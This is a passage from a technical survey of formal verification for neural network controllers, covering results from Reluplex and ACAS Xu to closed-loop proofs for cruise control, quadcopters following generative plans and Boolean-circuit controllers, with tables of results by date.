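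The researchers had no model of the real Atari game's dynamics, so they verified individual decisions. The 769-node tree takes seven variables extracted from the screen, according to the paper, although its description lists eight. Each leaf assigns one action to a box of states, so the distance from a given state to the nearest box with a different action is the largest disturbance that cannot change the decision. The researchers computed this distance for five random states in just under 2.9 seconds each. For a neural policy with the same inputs, Reluplex, an early neural network verifier, took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the states and failed to finish the fifth within an hour.

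Bastani and colleagues also extracted trees for a cart-pole with four state variables. A three-node tree was enough for a perfect score, and they used Z3 to prove in 1.5 seconds that it keeps the pole up for ten steps in a linear approximation of the plant. Neither the network nor its tree was stable, so for a stability proof they trained a new three-node tree on a conventional optimising controller, which involved no neural network. They verified the new tree's stability over a region that contains every state within 0.03 of upright and at rest.

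### Checking every state of a finite game

If a game has few enough states, a program can check the original network without analysing its neurons. It starts from the opening position, runs the network once to get its move, and follows every possible reply. It repeats this for each new position until it finds no new ones. This produces a finite graph, and Eliyahu and colleagues note that standard search algorithms can check safety and liveness on it in time polynomial in its size.

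In noughts and crosses, for example, if the network moves first, its opponent has at most 8, 6, 4 and 2 choices in turn, so there are at most 384 different games. If none of them ends in a loss, the network never loses. Checking this takes at most 249 evaluations, whether the network has ten neurons or a million, because it makes at most 1 + 8 + 48 + 192 = 249 decisions in which it has a choice.

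This method depends on the number of reachable states and hardly at all on network size. An Atari 2600 console has 128 bytes of working memory, or 1,024 bits, so its memory alone has 2¹⁰²⁴ possible settings. A deterministic game played by a deterministic policy from one starting state has only one run, which is easy to check but covers almost nothing. A useful proof must allow for different starts, random events or an opponent's choices, each of which multiplies the number of runs.

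With dice or other random events, the state graph becomes a Markov chain, in which every transition has a known probability. A model checker can then compute the probability of losing, exact up to rounding error. This method requires listing every state, which is impossible when states are continuous.

### Policies that choose at random

In *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2022) group continuous states and aim to bound the probability that a run reaches a failure state within *k* steps. Their policies are networks that assign a probability to each action.

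The method divides the states into regions with straight edges. For each region and action, it uses mixed-integer programming to find the lowest and highest probability that the network assigns to the action within the region. If the gap is too wide, the method splits the region, using sampled states to decide where to cut. It also computes a region that contains all the states each action can lead to. The regions form a finite graph in which each transition has a probability interval. A model checker then uses the worst-case probabilities in those intervals to compute an upper bound on the probability of failure.

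Wide intervals quickly weaken the bound. If a dangerous action has probability 0.01 at every step but the computed interval extends to 0.05, the true failure probability over seven steps is 6.8 per cent (1 − 0.99⁷), while the bound is 30 per cent (1 − 0.95⁷).

Bacci and Parker tested the method on small control problems. The table shows one of the best bounds for each. All three networks have two hidden layers.

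| Problem | Hidden neurons | Steps | Bound on failure probability | Regions in the graph | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball, wide range of starts | 64 | 20 | 0 | 6,273 | 33 minutes |
| Cruise control | 128 | 7 | 3.1% | 16,899 | 152 minutes |
| Inverted pendulum | 128 | 6 | 5.7% | 16,695 | 69 minutes |

The shape of the regions can change the result. For the bouncing ball, the analysis with octagons proved that failure is impossible within 20 steps. With rectangles and otherwise the same settings, it gave an upper bound of 63 per cent on the probability of failure, because some rectangles grew large enough to overlap the failure states.

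These results apply to the network itself over a finite run. They are formal bounds, not statistical guarantees, because the samples only guide the splitting. Bacci and Parker generally report the longest horizons they could check within three hours, which are short compared with the 50 steps of the competition's cruise-control problem. Most of the computation time goes into building the graph, which branches at every step over the possible actions and regions.

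### Small pixel changes in Atari games

Policies that play Atari games from the screen are far larger than any other network in this section. The standard deep Q-network of 2015 has 28,224 inputs (four greyscale frames of 84 × 84 pixels) and 21,632 hidden neurons. It scores each action and chooses the one with the highest score.

A verifier can certify one of these decisions by letting every pixel vary within a small range around its observed value. It computes a lower bound on the score of the chosen action and upper bounds on the scores of the others. If the lower bound exceeds all the upper bounds, no allowed change to the pixels can alter the decision. Even if each pixel can change by only one brightness level, the certificate covers up to 3²⁸²²⁴ inputs. Marzari and colleagues explain that ordinary network verifiers can perform this check directly.

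Certified decisions can add up to a certified run in one special case, when the disturbance affects only what the policy sees and the game is deterministic. Each certified decision then leaves the policy's action unchanged, so the game moves to the same next state. If every decision along the run is certified, the whole run stays the same, including its final score. A single uncertified decision breaks this argument, because a different action could lead to states that nobody has checked.

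The result covers one recorded game from one starting state. It shows only that the disturbance does not change the game, which could also be true of a policy that loses. The large number of inputs therefore does not make this a larger closed-loop proof than those for Aurora or toy Pong.

### Results by date

| Year | Source | What the proof covers | Inputs or state variables | Size | Grade of claim |
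|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Bastani and colleagues | Toy Pong, repaired decision tree never loses | 5 | About 31 nodes | Unlimited time |
| 2018 | Bastani and colleagues | Atari Pong, decision tree near five states | 7 | 769 nodes | Single decision |
| 2019 | Kazak and colleagues | DeepRM schedules a large job on an idle system | At least 2,400, most of them fixed | 20 neurons | Single decision |
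| 2021 | Eliyahu and colleagues | Pensieve does not keep choosing higher resolutions on a slow connection | 25 | 384 neurons | Finite horizon, up to 8 decisions |
| 2021 | Amir and colleagues | Aurora lowers its rate at least once in five decisions under heavy loss | 30 | 48 neurons | Unlimited time, loose environment model |
| 2021 | Amir and colleagues | Pensieve never prefers the highest resolution on a slow connection | 25, most of them fixed | 384 neurons | Single decision, valid at every step |
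| 2022 | Bacci and Parker | Bouncing ball never fails | 2 | 64 neurons | Finite horizon, 20 steps |
| 2022 | Bacci and Parker | Inverted pendulum fails with probability at most 5.7% | 2 | 128 neurons | Finite horizon, 6 steps, bound on probability |

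## Larger networks: single decisions, camera inputs and small verified parts

Verifiers can prove properties of networks with millions of neurons when the proof covers one decision and a small range of inputs. The closed-loop proofs described so far cover networks of up to about 1,000 neurons. Researchers have still obtained closed-loop guarantees for some systems that steer by camera or plan with a large generative model, either by replacing the camera with a second network or by certifying only a small controller that carries out the large network's plans.

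### From 20 neurons to 300

Ten years ago, even a single decision was hard to verify. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) report in *Reluplex* that earlier dedicated tools had handled only very small networks, such as one with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Another method worked on larger networks, but only for input regions so small that no ReLU changed sign. This restriction makes the problem linear, but the result does not cover inputs outside the region.

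Reluplex extends the simplex method, the standard algorithm for solving linear constraints. Simplex starts with values that may violate some constraints and corrects the violations one at a time. Reluplex gives each ReLU neuron one variable for its input and another for its output. At first, their values may not match the ReLU function, and Reluplex corrects these mismatches in the same way.

For example, suppose we want an *x* between 0 and 1 for which the controller from the worked loop, *u* = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(−*x*), outputs at least 0.5.

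1. All variables start at zero, so *u* is too small.
2. Reluplex raises the first neuron's output to 0.5, which makes *u* equal to 0.5. The neuron's input is still zero, so its input and output now disagree.
3. It raises that input to 0.5, which means *x* = 0.5. The second neuron's input becomes −0.5 and its output stays at zero, as it should, so the search ends with an answer.

If we ask for *u* ≤ −0.5 instead, the bound *x* ≥ 0 forces the second neuron's output to zero. Then *u* cannot be negative, so no such *x* exists. Neither search had to consider a neuron's positive and negative cases separately. In harder problems, Reluplex splits a neuron into those two cases after repairing it five times. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about a tenth of the neurons settled all the others.

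Reluplex was tested on an early neural version of ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft. Engineers had replaced the original lookup table, which took up more than 2 GB, with 45 networks that together take up less than 3 MB. Each network handles one combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and it scores five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. It has six hidden layers of 50 neurons each, for a total of 300 hidden neurons and 13,305 parameters.

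| Property | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold if the other aircraft is distant and much slower | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 |
| "Clear of conflict" is never the worst-scored advisory under similar conditions | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 |
| The advisory is never "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is directly ahead (two versions) | 42 for each | Proved for all |
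| The advisory is "strong right" if the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left | 1 | Proved |
| The advisory is never a strong turn if vertical separation is large | 1 | No answer |
| After "weak left" with large vertical separation, the advisory is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated |

Three further properties, each checked on one network, also held. The 41 proofs of the first property took nearly 110 hours in total. General-purpose solvers could not have done this work. Katz and colleagues tried five of them on eight much simpler queries, and none answered more than three within four hours. Reluplex answered all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each.

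The 35 violations were acceptable, because the networks are biased towards repeating their previous advisory even when the other aircraft is far away. The last violation listed in the table was a real fault, in which the network's output differed from the lookup table's. The developers planned to retrain the network.

The size of the input region affected the running time as much as the network did. Katz and colleagues also checked how far the inputs could move from a given point without changing the advisory. On the same network and around the same point, verification took 6 seconds for a range of 0.01 in each direction and 14,560 seconds for a range of 0.1.

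These results are not quite formal certificates, because Reluplex computed in double precision, which introduces rounding errors. It measured the accumulated error after every 5,000 pivot steps and restored its equations from the originals if the error exceeded 10⁻⁶. Katz and colleagues say that this raises confidence in the results but does not guarantee soundness.

### The same networks in the loop

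None of the Reluplex properties shows that two aircraft avoid each other, a question Katz and colleagues left open. A network could correctly issue a turn advisory instead of "clear of conflict" at every step and still alternate between left and right until the aircraft collide. The closed loop is also harder to analyse than a single decision, because each advisory determines which of the 45 networks runs next.

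Bak and Tran (2022) answered it in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*. They rounded the networks' inputs to a grid, so that each cell has one advisory, and worked backwards from collisions to find which starting states could lead to them. They made assumptions that favoured the system, namely perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows advisories instantly, and an intruder that only flies straight. Where the proof failed, they refined the grid, and eventually found collisions that also occur with the original, unrounded networks. The networks that satisfied most of the single-decision properties are therefore unsafe in closed loop.

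A single-decision proof can establish safety in the loop if the property is chosen for that purpose. The vancomycin controller is one example, and *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) presents a general method. Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for proving facts about systems that combine differential equations with discrete decisions. An engineer first writes a control envelope, a rule that defines which actions are allowed in each state, and uses the logic to prove that any controller that obeys it stays safe for unlimited time. A network verifier then checks that the network always obeys the rule.

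Cruise control has a simple envelope. Let *p* be the distance to a car ahead that moves at constant speed, *w* the speed at which the gap is closing, and *A* the strongest braking. The car needs a distance of *w*²/(2*A*) to stop closing the gap, so it can still avoid a collision as long as

*p* > *w*²/(2*A*).

If the car brakes at a rate *a* for a control period *t*, *p* becomes *p* − *wt* + ½*at*² and *w* becomes *w* − *at*. Full braking leaves *p* − *w*²/(2*A*) unchanged while the gap is closing. Every state that satisfies the inequality therefore has an allowed action, and the network only has to choose an action that keeps the inequality true. The verifier needs only one copy of the network, however long the car drives.

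Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, applied the method's verifier, NCubeV, to this problem. The controller has four layers of 64 neurons (256 neurons and about 12,700 parameters). It initially crashed in 12.7 per cent of simulated runs. Kresse and colleagues repeatedly retrained it on the violations NCubeV found until none remained, which took about half an hour on average. The resulting unlimited-time proof covers eight times as many neurons as the largest Lyapunov proof, although the plant has only two state variables.

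The model also makes the controller's task easier by allowing accelerations of up to 100 metres per second squared, about ten times that of gravity. A car closing at 20 metres per second therefore needs only 2 metres to match the speed of the car ahead, whereas real brakes would need much more. The same formula applies to real brakes with a smaller *A*, but the network would have to be verified again.

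Teuber and colleagues also proved that networks that advise aircraft to climb or descend are safe for unlimited time in two scenarios. In other scenarios, they mapped the regions where the networks fail. This vertical system is separate from ACAS Xu, which advises turns, so the proof does not contradict the collisions Bak and Tran found. The method depends on finding a good envelope. Finding one took one line of algebra for cruise control, but it can be as hard as finding a barrier function when many state variables interact.

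### Networks with millions of parameters

Verifiers that analyze a network on its own have scaled up much faster than closed-loop tools. Akinwande and colleagues attribute this to linear bound propagation combined with branch-and-bound, which runs well on graphics processors.

A yearly competition, VNN-COMP, compares these verifiers. Under its rules, all tools read networks and properties in the same standard formats and run on cloud machines of equal cost, and participants choose their settings before the organisers publish the final tests (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024, *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*). The 2025 competition had eight teams, 16 regular benchmarks and nine extended benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

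One of the largest networks in the competition's history is VGG-16, an image classifier added to the benchmarks in 2022. It has 138 million parameters and about 13.6 million hidden neurons, roughly 70,000 times as many neurons as the competition quadrotor's controller. The property to verify is robustness, which means the classifier must give the same answer when some of the image's 150,528 input values change slightly. Depending on the problem, the change ranges from a single pixel to the whole image.

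A proof can cover so many neurons in the single-pixel problems because only one input value varies, so the possible inputs form a line segment. Along this segment, a ReLU network is a piecewise-linear function of one variable, and most neurons keep the same sign. A verifier can trace this function from one end to the other, whatever the network's size. If every pixel can vary, the inputs fill a box with 150,528 dimensions, and far more neurons can take either sign.

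VGG-16 is not a controller, and a robustness proof would mean little for a controller because the unchanged output may be wrong, as with the Atari certificates, and a moving vehicle's camera captures a different image at every step.

### Replacing the camera with a network

A closed-loop proof requires knowing which inputs the controller can receive in each state. In a plain corridor, geometry determines a LiDAR sensor's readings. But nobody has a formula for every image a camera might capture when an aircraft is two metres left of the centreline, because the image also depends on the light, the weather and marks on the ground.

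Letting each pixel vary within a fixed range around a reference image does not solve the problem, because most images in that set contain random noise that no camera would produce, and a photograph of the same scene in evening light falls far outside the set.

A conditional generative network can stand in for the camera. It takes the state and a few extra numbers, called latent variables, and outputs an image. Training continues until a second network can no longer distinguish these images from real ones taken in the same state. For a given state, different latent values produce different images, so limiting each latent variable to a fixed range defines a set of images for every state.

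The generator also reduces the number of uncertain inputs. When its output feeds directly into the controller, the two form one network that takes the state and the latent variables as inputs. The pixels become an internal layer, so a system with thousands of pixels may have only four uncertain inputs.

The verifier has to bound the two networks together because separate ranges for each pixel would lose the relationships between pixels, just as interval bounds lost the link between state and action in the worked loop.

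Cai, Fan and Bak (2025) extended this idea to the whole loop in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems Using Composition and Unrolling*. They combined the generator (the camera model), the controller and the plant's equations into one network for a single control step, which preserves the relationship between each state and the action chosen there. To perform symbolic reachability over several steps at once, they chained copies of this network and used existing network verifiers to bound the result.

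They tested the method on two systems. In the first, an aircraft taxis along a runway using images of 128 pixels. An earlier method, which handled the plant separately, produced a final reachable set 2.75 times as large as theirs. The second is an emergency braking system whose image generator outputs 3,072 pixel values, 24 times as many as in the first. The earlier method could not prove that any starting state was safe, while the new one could.

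Chaining adds uncertain inputs as well as neurons. Glare or shadows can change from one image to the next, so each step needs its own latent variables. If a generator has two latent variables, ten chained steps have 20 uncertain inputs in addition to the state variables.

The proof holds for the generator's images. Extending it to a real camera requires assuming that for every real image, the generator can use latent values within the allowed range to produce an image that leads the controller to the same action. Training does not guarantee this. For example, if the training photographs were all taken on dry days, the generator may be unable to produce images of a wet runway. Comparing generated images with new photographs can give only statistical support for the assumption. The racing-car study had the same problem, because its sensor model left out reflections.

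Lin and colleagues' taxiing proof needs no generator and would work with an image network of any size. But its bounds on the network's errors also depend on a sample of images.

### Verifying the controller that follows the plan

Robots increasingly get their routes from generative models, which produce varied plans from images or written instructions and often contain millions of parameters. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (Nath, Yin and Chou, 2025) takes a finished plan from such a model and proves that a small second network can follow it safely, without trying to verify the generative model itself.

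The plan is a list of states, one for each time step. At every step, the small network, called the tracking controller, receives the differences between the vehicle's current state and the next few planned states, and chooses an action that reduces them. The plan is fixed before verification starts, so the planner does not appear in the proof. The verifier bounds the behavior of the tracking controller and vehicle together over the whole horizon, for all starting states in a small box and all disturbances up to a given size.

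In the largest test, a quadcopter with 12 state variables has to fly around a sphere of radius 1 metre in a workspace 5 metres on each side. A diffusion model, which creates a plan by gradually removing noise from random numbers, supplies the route, and a controller with two hidden layers of eight neurons tracks it. The proof covers 100 steps of 0.05 seconds and took 36 minutes, with the starting box split into four.

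| | Competition quadrotor | Quadcopter following a plan |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 12 | 12 |
| Hidden neurons in the verified network | 192 | 16 |
| Control steps | 50 | 100 |
| Neuron evaluations | 9,600 | 1,600 |
| Time model | Continuous | Discrete steps |

Tracking needs so few neurons because the planner has already solved the hard part. Nath and colleagues used a larger network, a neural planner with three hidden layers of 256 neurons each. Its simulated runs stayed close together, but the computed reachable set grew without limit.

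The plant can also be a network. For a quadcopter with six state variables, Nath and colleagues replaced the equations of motion with a trained model of three 64-neuron layers, so their proof covers only the model and not the original equations. The tracking controller had 32 neurons, so the verifier had to handle 224 neurons per step, or 22,400 neuron evaluations over 100 steps. This took about a minute with 25 starting boxes.

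Their comparison with random testing shows that a reachable set can reveal a danger that random tests rarely encounter. In one scenario, a million simulated runs of 100 steps produced only seven collisions. The reachable set, computed without simulation, overlapped the obstacle. That overlap alone would have been inconclusive, but the seven collisions confirm that the danger was real.

#### What the certificate leaves out

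Each certificate applies to one plan, one starting box, and obstacles in known positions. If the planner produces a new route during operation, no proof covers it, and 36 minutes is too long to wait for one. Nath and colleagues therefore build a library of certified plans in advance. When the planner proposes a route, the robot follows the most similar plan in the library.

A larger library makes the robot's behaviour more like the planner's. Suppose a random plan has probability *q* of being close enough to the proposed one. Then

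*C* ≥ ln(1/α)/*q*

plans are enough to include a close match with probability at least 1 − α. With *q* = 0.1 and α = 0.01, that is 47 plans. This calculation concerns only similarity. Every plan in the library is safe to follow, even if none resembles the planner's proposal.

The gain in safety comes partly from discarding plans that fail verification. Of 126 plans from a diffusion model for the six-variable quadcopter, 78.5 per cent were safe when the vehicle executed them directly, and 94.4 per cent were safe with the tracking controller. For routes that a vision-language model proposed for a wheeled robot, tracking alone was safe in only 16 per cent of 50 trials. The plans that passed verification were safe from every state in the starting box. If a planner rarely proposes a safe route, building the library takes many attempts.

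The starting boxes are also small. When Nath and colleagues tried to steer a large set of starting states onto one plan, the reachable set grew out of bounds. They had to divide the starting set into a grid and give each cell its own plan, which becomes impractical when many state variables are uncertain.

### Controllers made of cells and circuits

Researchers can build a controller that is easy to verify in full instead of leaving a network out of the proof. An abstraction-based controller divides the state space into boxes, called policy cells, and always takes the same action within a cell. The verifier looks up each cell's action, so it doesn't have to approximate the controller.

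In the worked loop, suppose the cell from 0.5 to 1 has the action *u* = 0.75. The next state is *x* − 0.375, so the set [0.5, 1] moves to exactly [0.125, 0.625]. This set crosses the cell boundary at 0.5, so the verifier splits it there and continues with two pieces. The set keeps its width because a constant action moves every state in the cell by the same amount. The original controller would have shrunk it to [0.25, 0.5]. A cell-based controller needs small cells to steer precisely, and the verifier has to merge pieces that land in the same cell to stop their number from growing.

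Kresse and colleagues use controllers that can be trained by gradient descent and then run as Boolean circuits. The circuit compares each state variable with a series of thresholds, which define the cells. The results pass through two layers of lookup tables. Each table stores an output for each of the 64 combinations of six input bits. The circuit then selects the action by counting the ones in the last layer's output. It does no floating-point multiplication, so the deployed controller computes exactly what the verifier analysed. This removes one of the two sources of rounding error in a closed-loop proof.

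Their method, ReachECO, also repairs controllers that fail verification. It computes reachable sets forward until one could enter the unsafe region, then looks for another action in the cell where this happened. If no action helps, the mistake happened earlier, so the method goes back one step and searches for a sequence of safe actions from there. Repairs for different failures may require different actions in the same cell, so a constraint solver looks for a combination that works for all the failures. A small extra circuit then changes the action only in the affected cells.

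| | Cruise control | Spacecraft docking | Car avoiding obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variables | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Lookup tables in the controller | 256 | 2,048 | Not stated |
| Policy cells | 6,724 | 689 million | 40,000 |
| Cells repaired | 153 on average | 0, 5 and 3,309 in three controllers | 39 |
| Time to verify and repair | 19 seconds on average | 15 to 65 minutes | 42 seconds |

For cruise control, the reachable sets stopped growing within 200 steps, so the proof holds for unlimited time. Before repair, the five controllers crashed in 12 to 33 per cent of simulated runs. The certified starting set covers about 96 per cent of the states within 100 metres from which a closing car can still avoid a collision. The unrealistic braking limit also applies here.

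The docking result is more surprising, because no competition tool has verified this plant from the full initial set. Kresse and colleagues start from an even larger set, with positions between 70 and 120 along each axis and the same velocity ranges. The speed limit is also the same, so the margin at the start is just as small. All three circuits passed, and the proof covers the more than 850 control steps until the spacecraft docks. The result doesn't solve the benchmark itself, because the competition's own 512-neuron controller remains unverified.

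The car's controller had been safe in all 1,000 simulated runs, but it needed repair because the reachable set touched an obstacle at the third step. Several of the repaired cells lie in regions that the simulations almost never visited. The repair may have removed a rare failure, or the verification method may have been too conservative to prove that an already safe controller was safe. Kresse and colleagues do not determine which.

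Dimension limits what can be verified here, as it does for grids. With the docking controller's 162 intervals per variable, a 12-variable plant would have about 3 × 10²⁶ cells. A verifier only has to examine the cells the loop can reach, but their number also tends to grow quickly with dimension. Kresse and colleagues tested nothing above four state variables and call higher dimensions the most important remaining challenge.

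### Results by date

| Year | Source | What the proof covers | Size of the verified part | Grade of claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Katz and colleagues | ACAS Xu advisories in stated input regions | 300 neurons and 5 inputs per network | Single decision, subject to rounding error |
| 2022 | Bak and Tran | ACAS Xu in the loop | 45 networks of 300 neurons, one active at a time | Safety disproved |
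| From 2022 | VNN-COMP | VGG-16 keeps its answer near given images | 13.6 million neurons, 138 million parameters | Single decision |
| 2024 | Teuber and colleagues | Vertical collision avoidance in two scenarios | One network decision at a time | Unlimited time |
| 2025 | Cai, Fan and Bak | Emergency braking with generated images | Controller and a generator with 3,072 outputs | Finite horizon, for generated images only |
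| 2025 | Nath and colleagues | Quadcopter with 12 state variables follows a fixed plan | 16 neurons, planner unverified | Finite horizon, 100 steps |
| 2026 | Kresse and colleagues, with NCubeV | Cruise control with a ReLU network | 2 state variables, 256 neurons | Unlimited time |
| 2026 | Kresse and colleagues | Cruise control with a Boolean circuit | 2 state variables, 256 lookup tables | Unlimited time |
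| 2026 | Kresse and colleagues | Spacecraft docking with a Boolean circuit | 4 state variables, 2,048 lookup tables | Finite horizon, until docked |
| 2026 | Kresse and colleagues | Car avoids two obstacles | 4 state variables, 40,000 cells | Finite horizon, until the goal |
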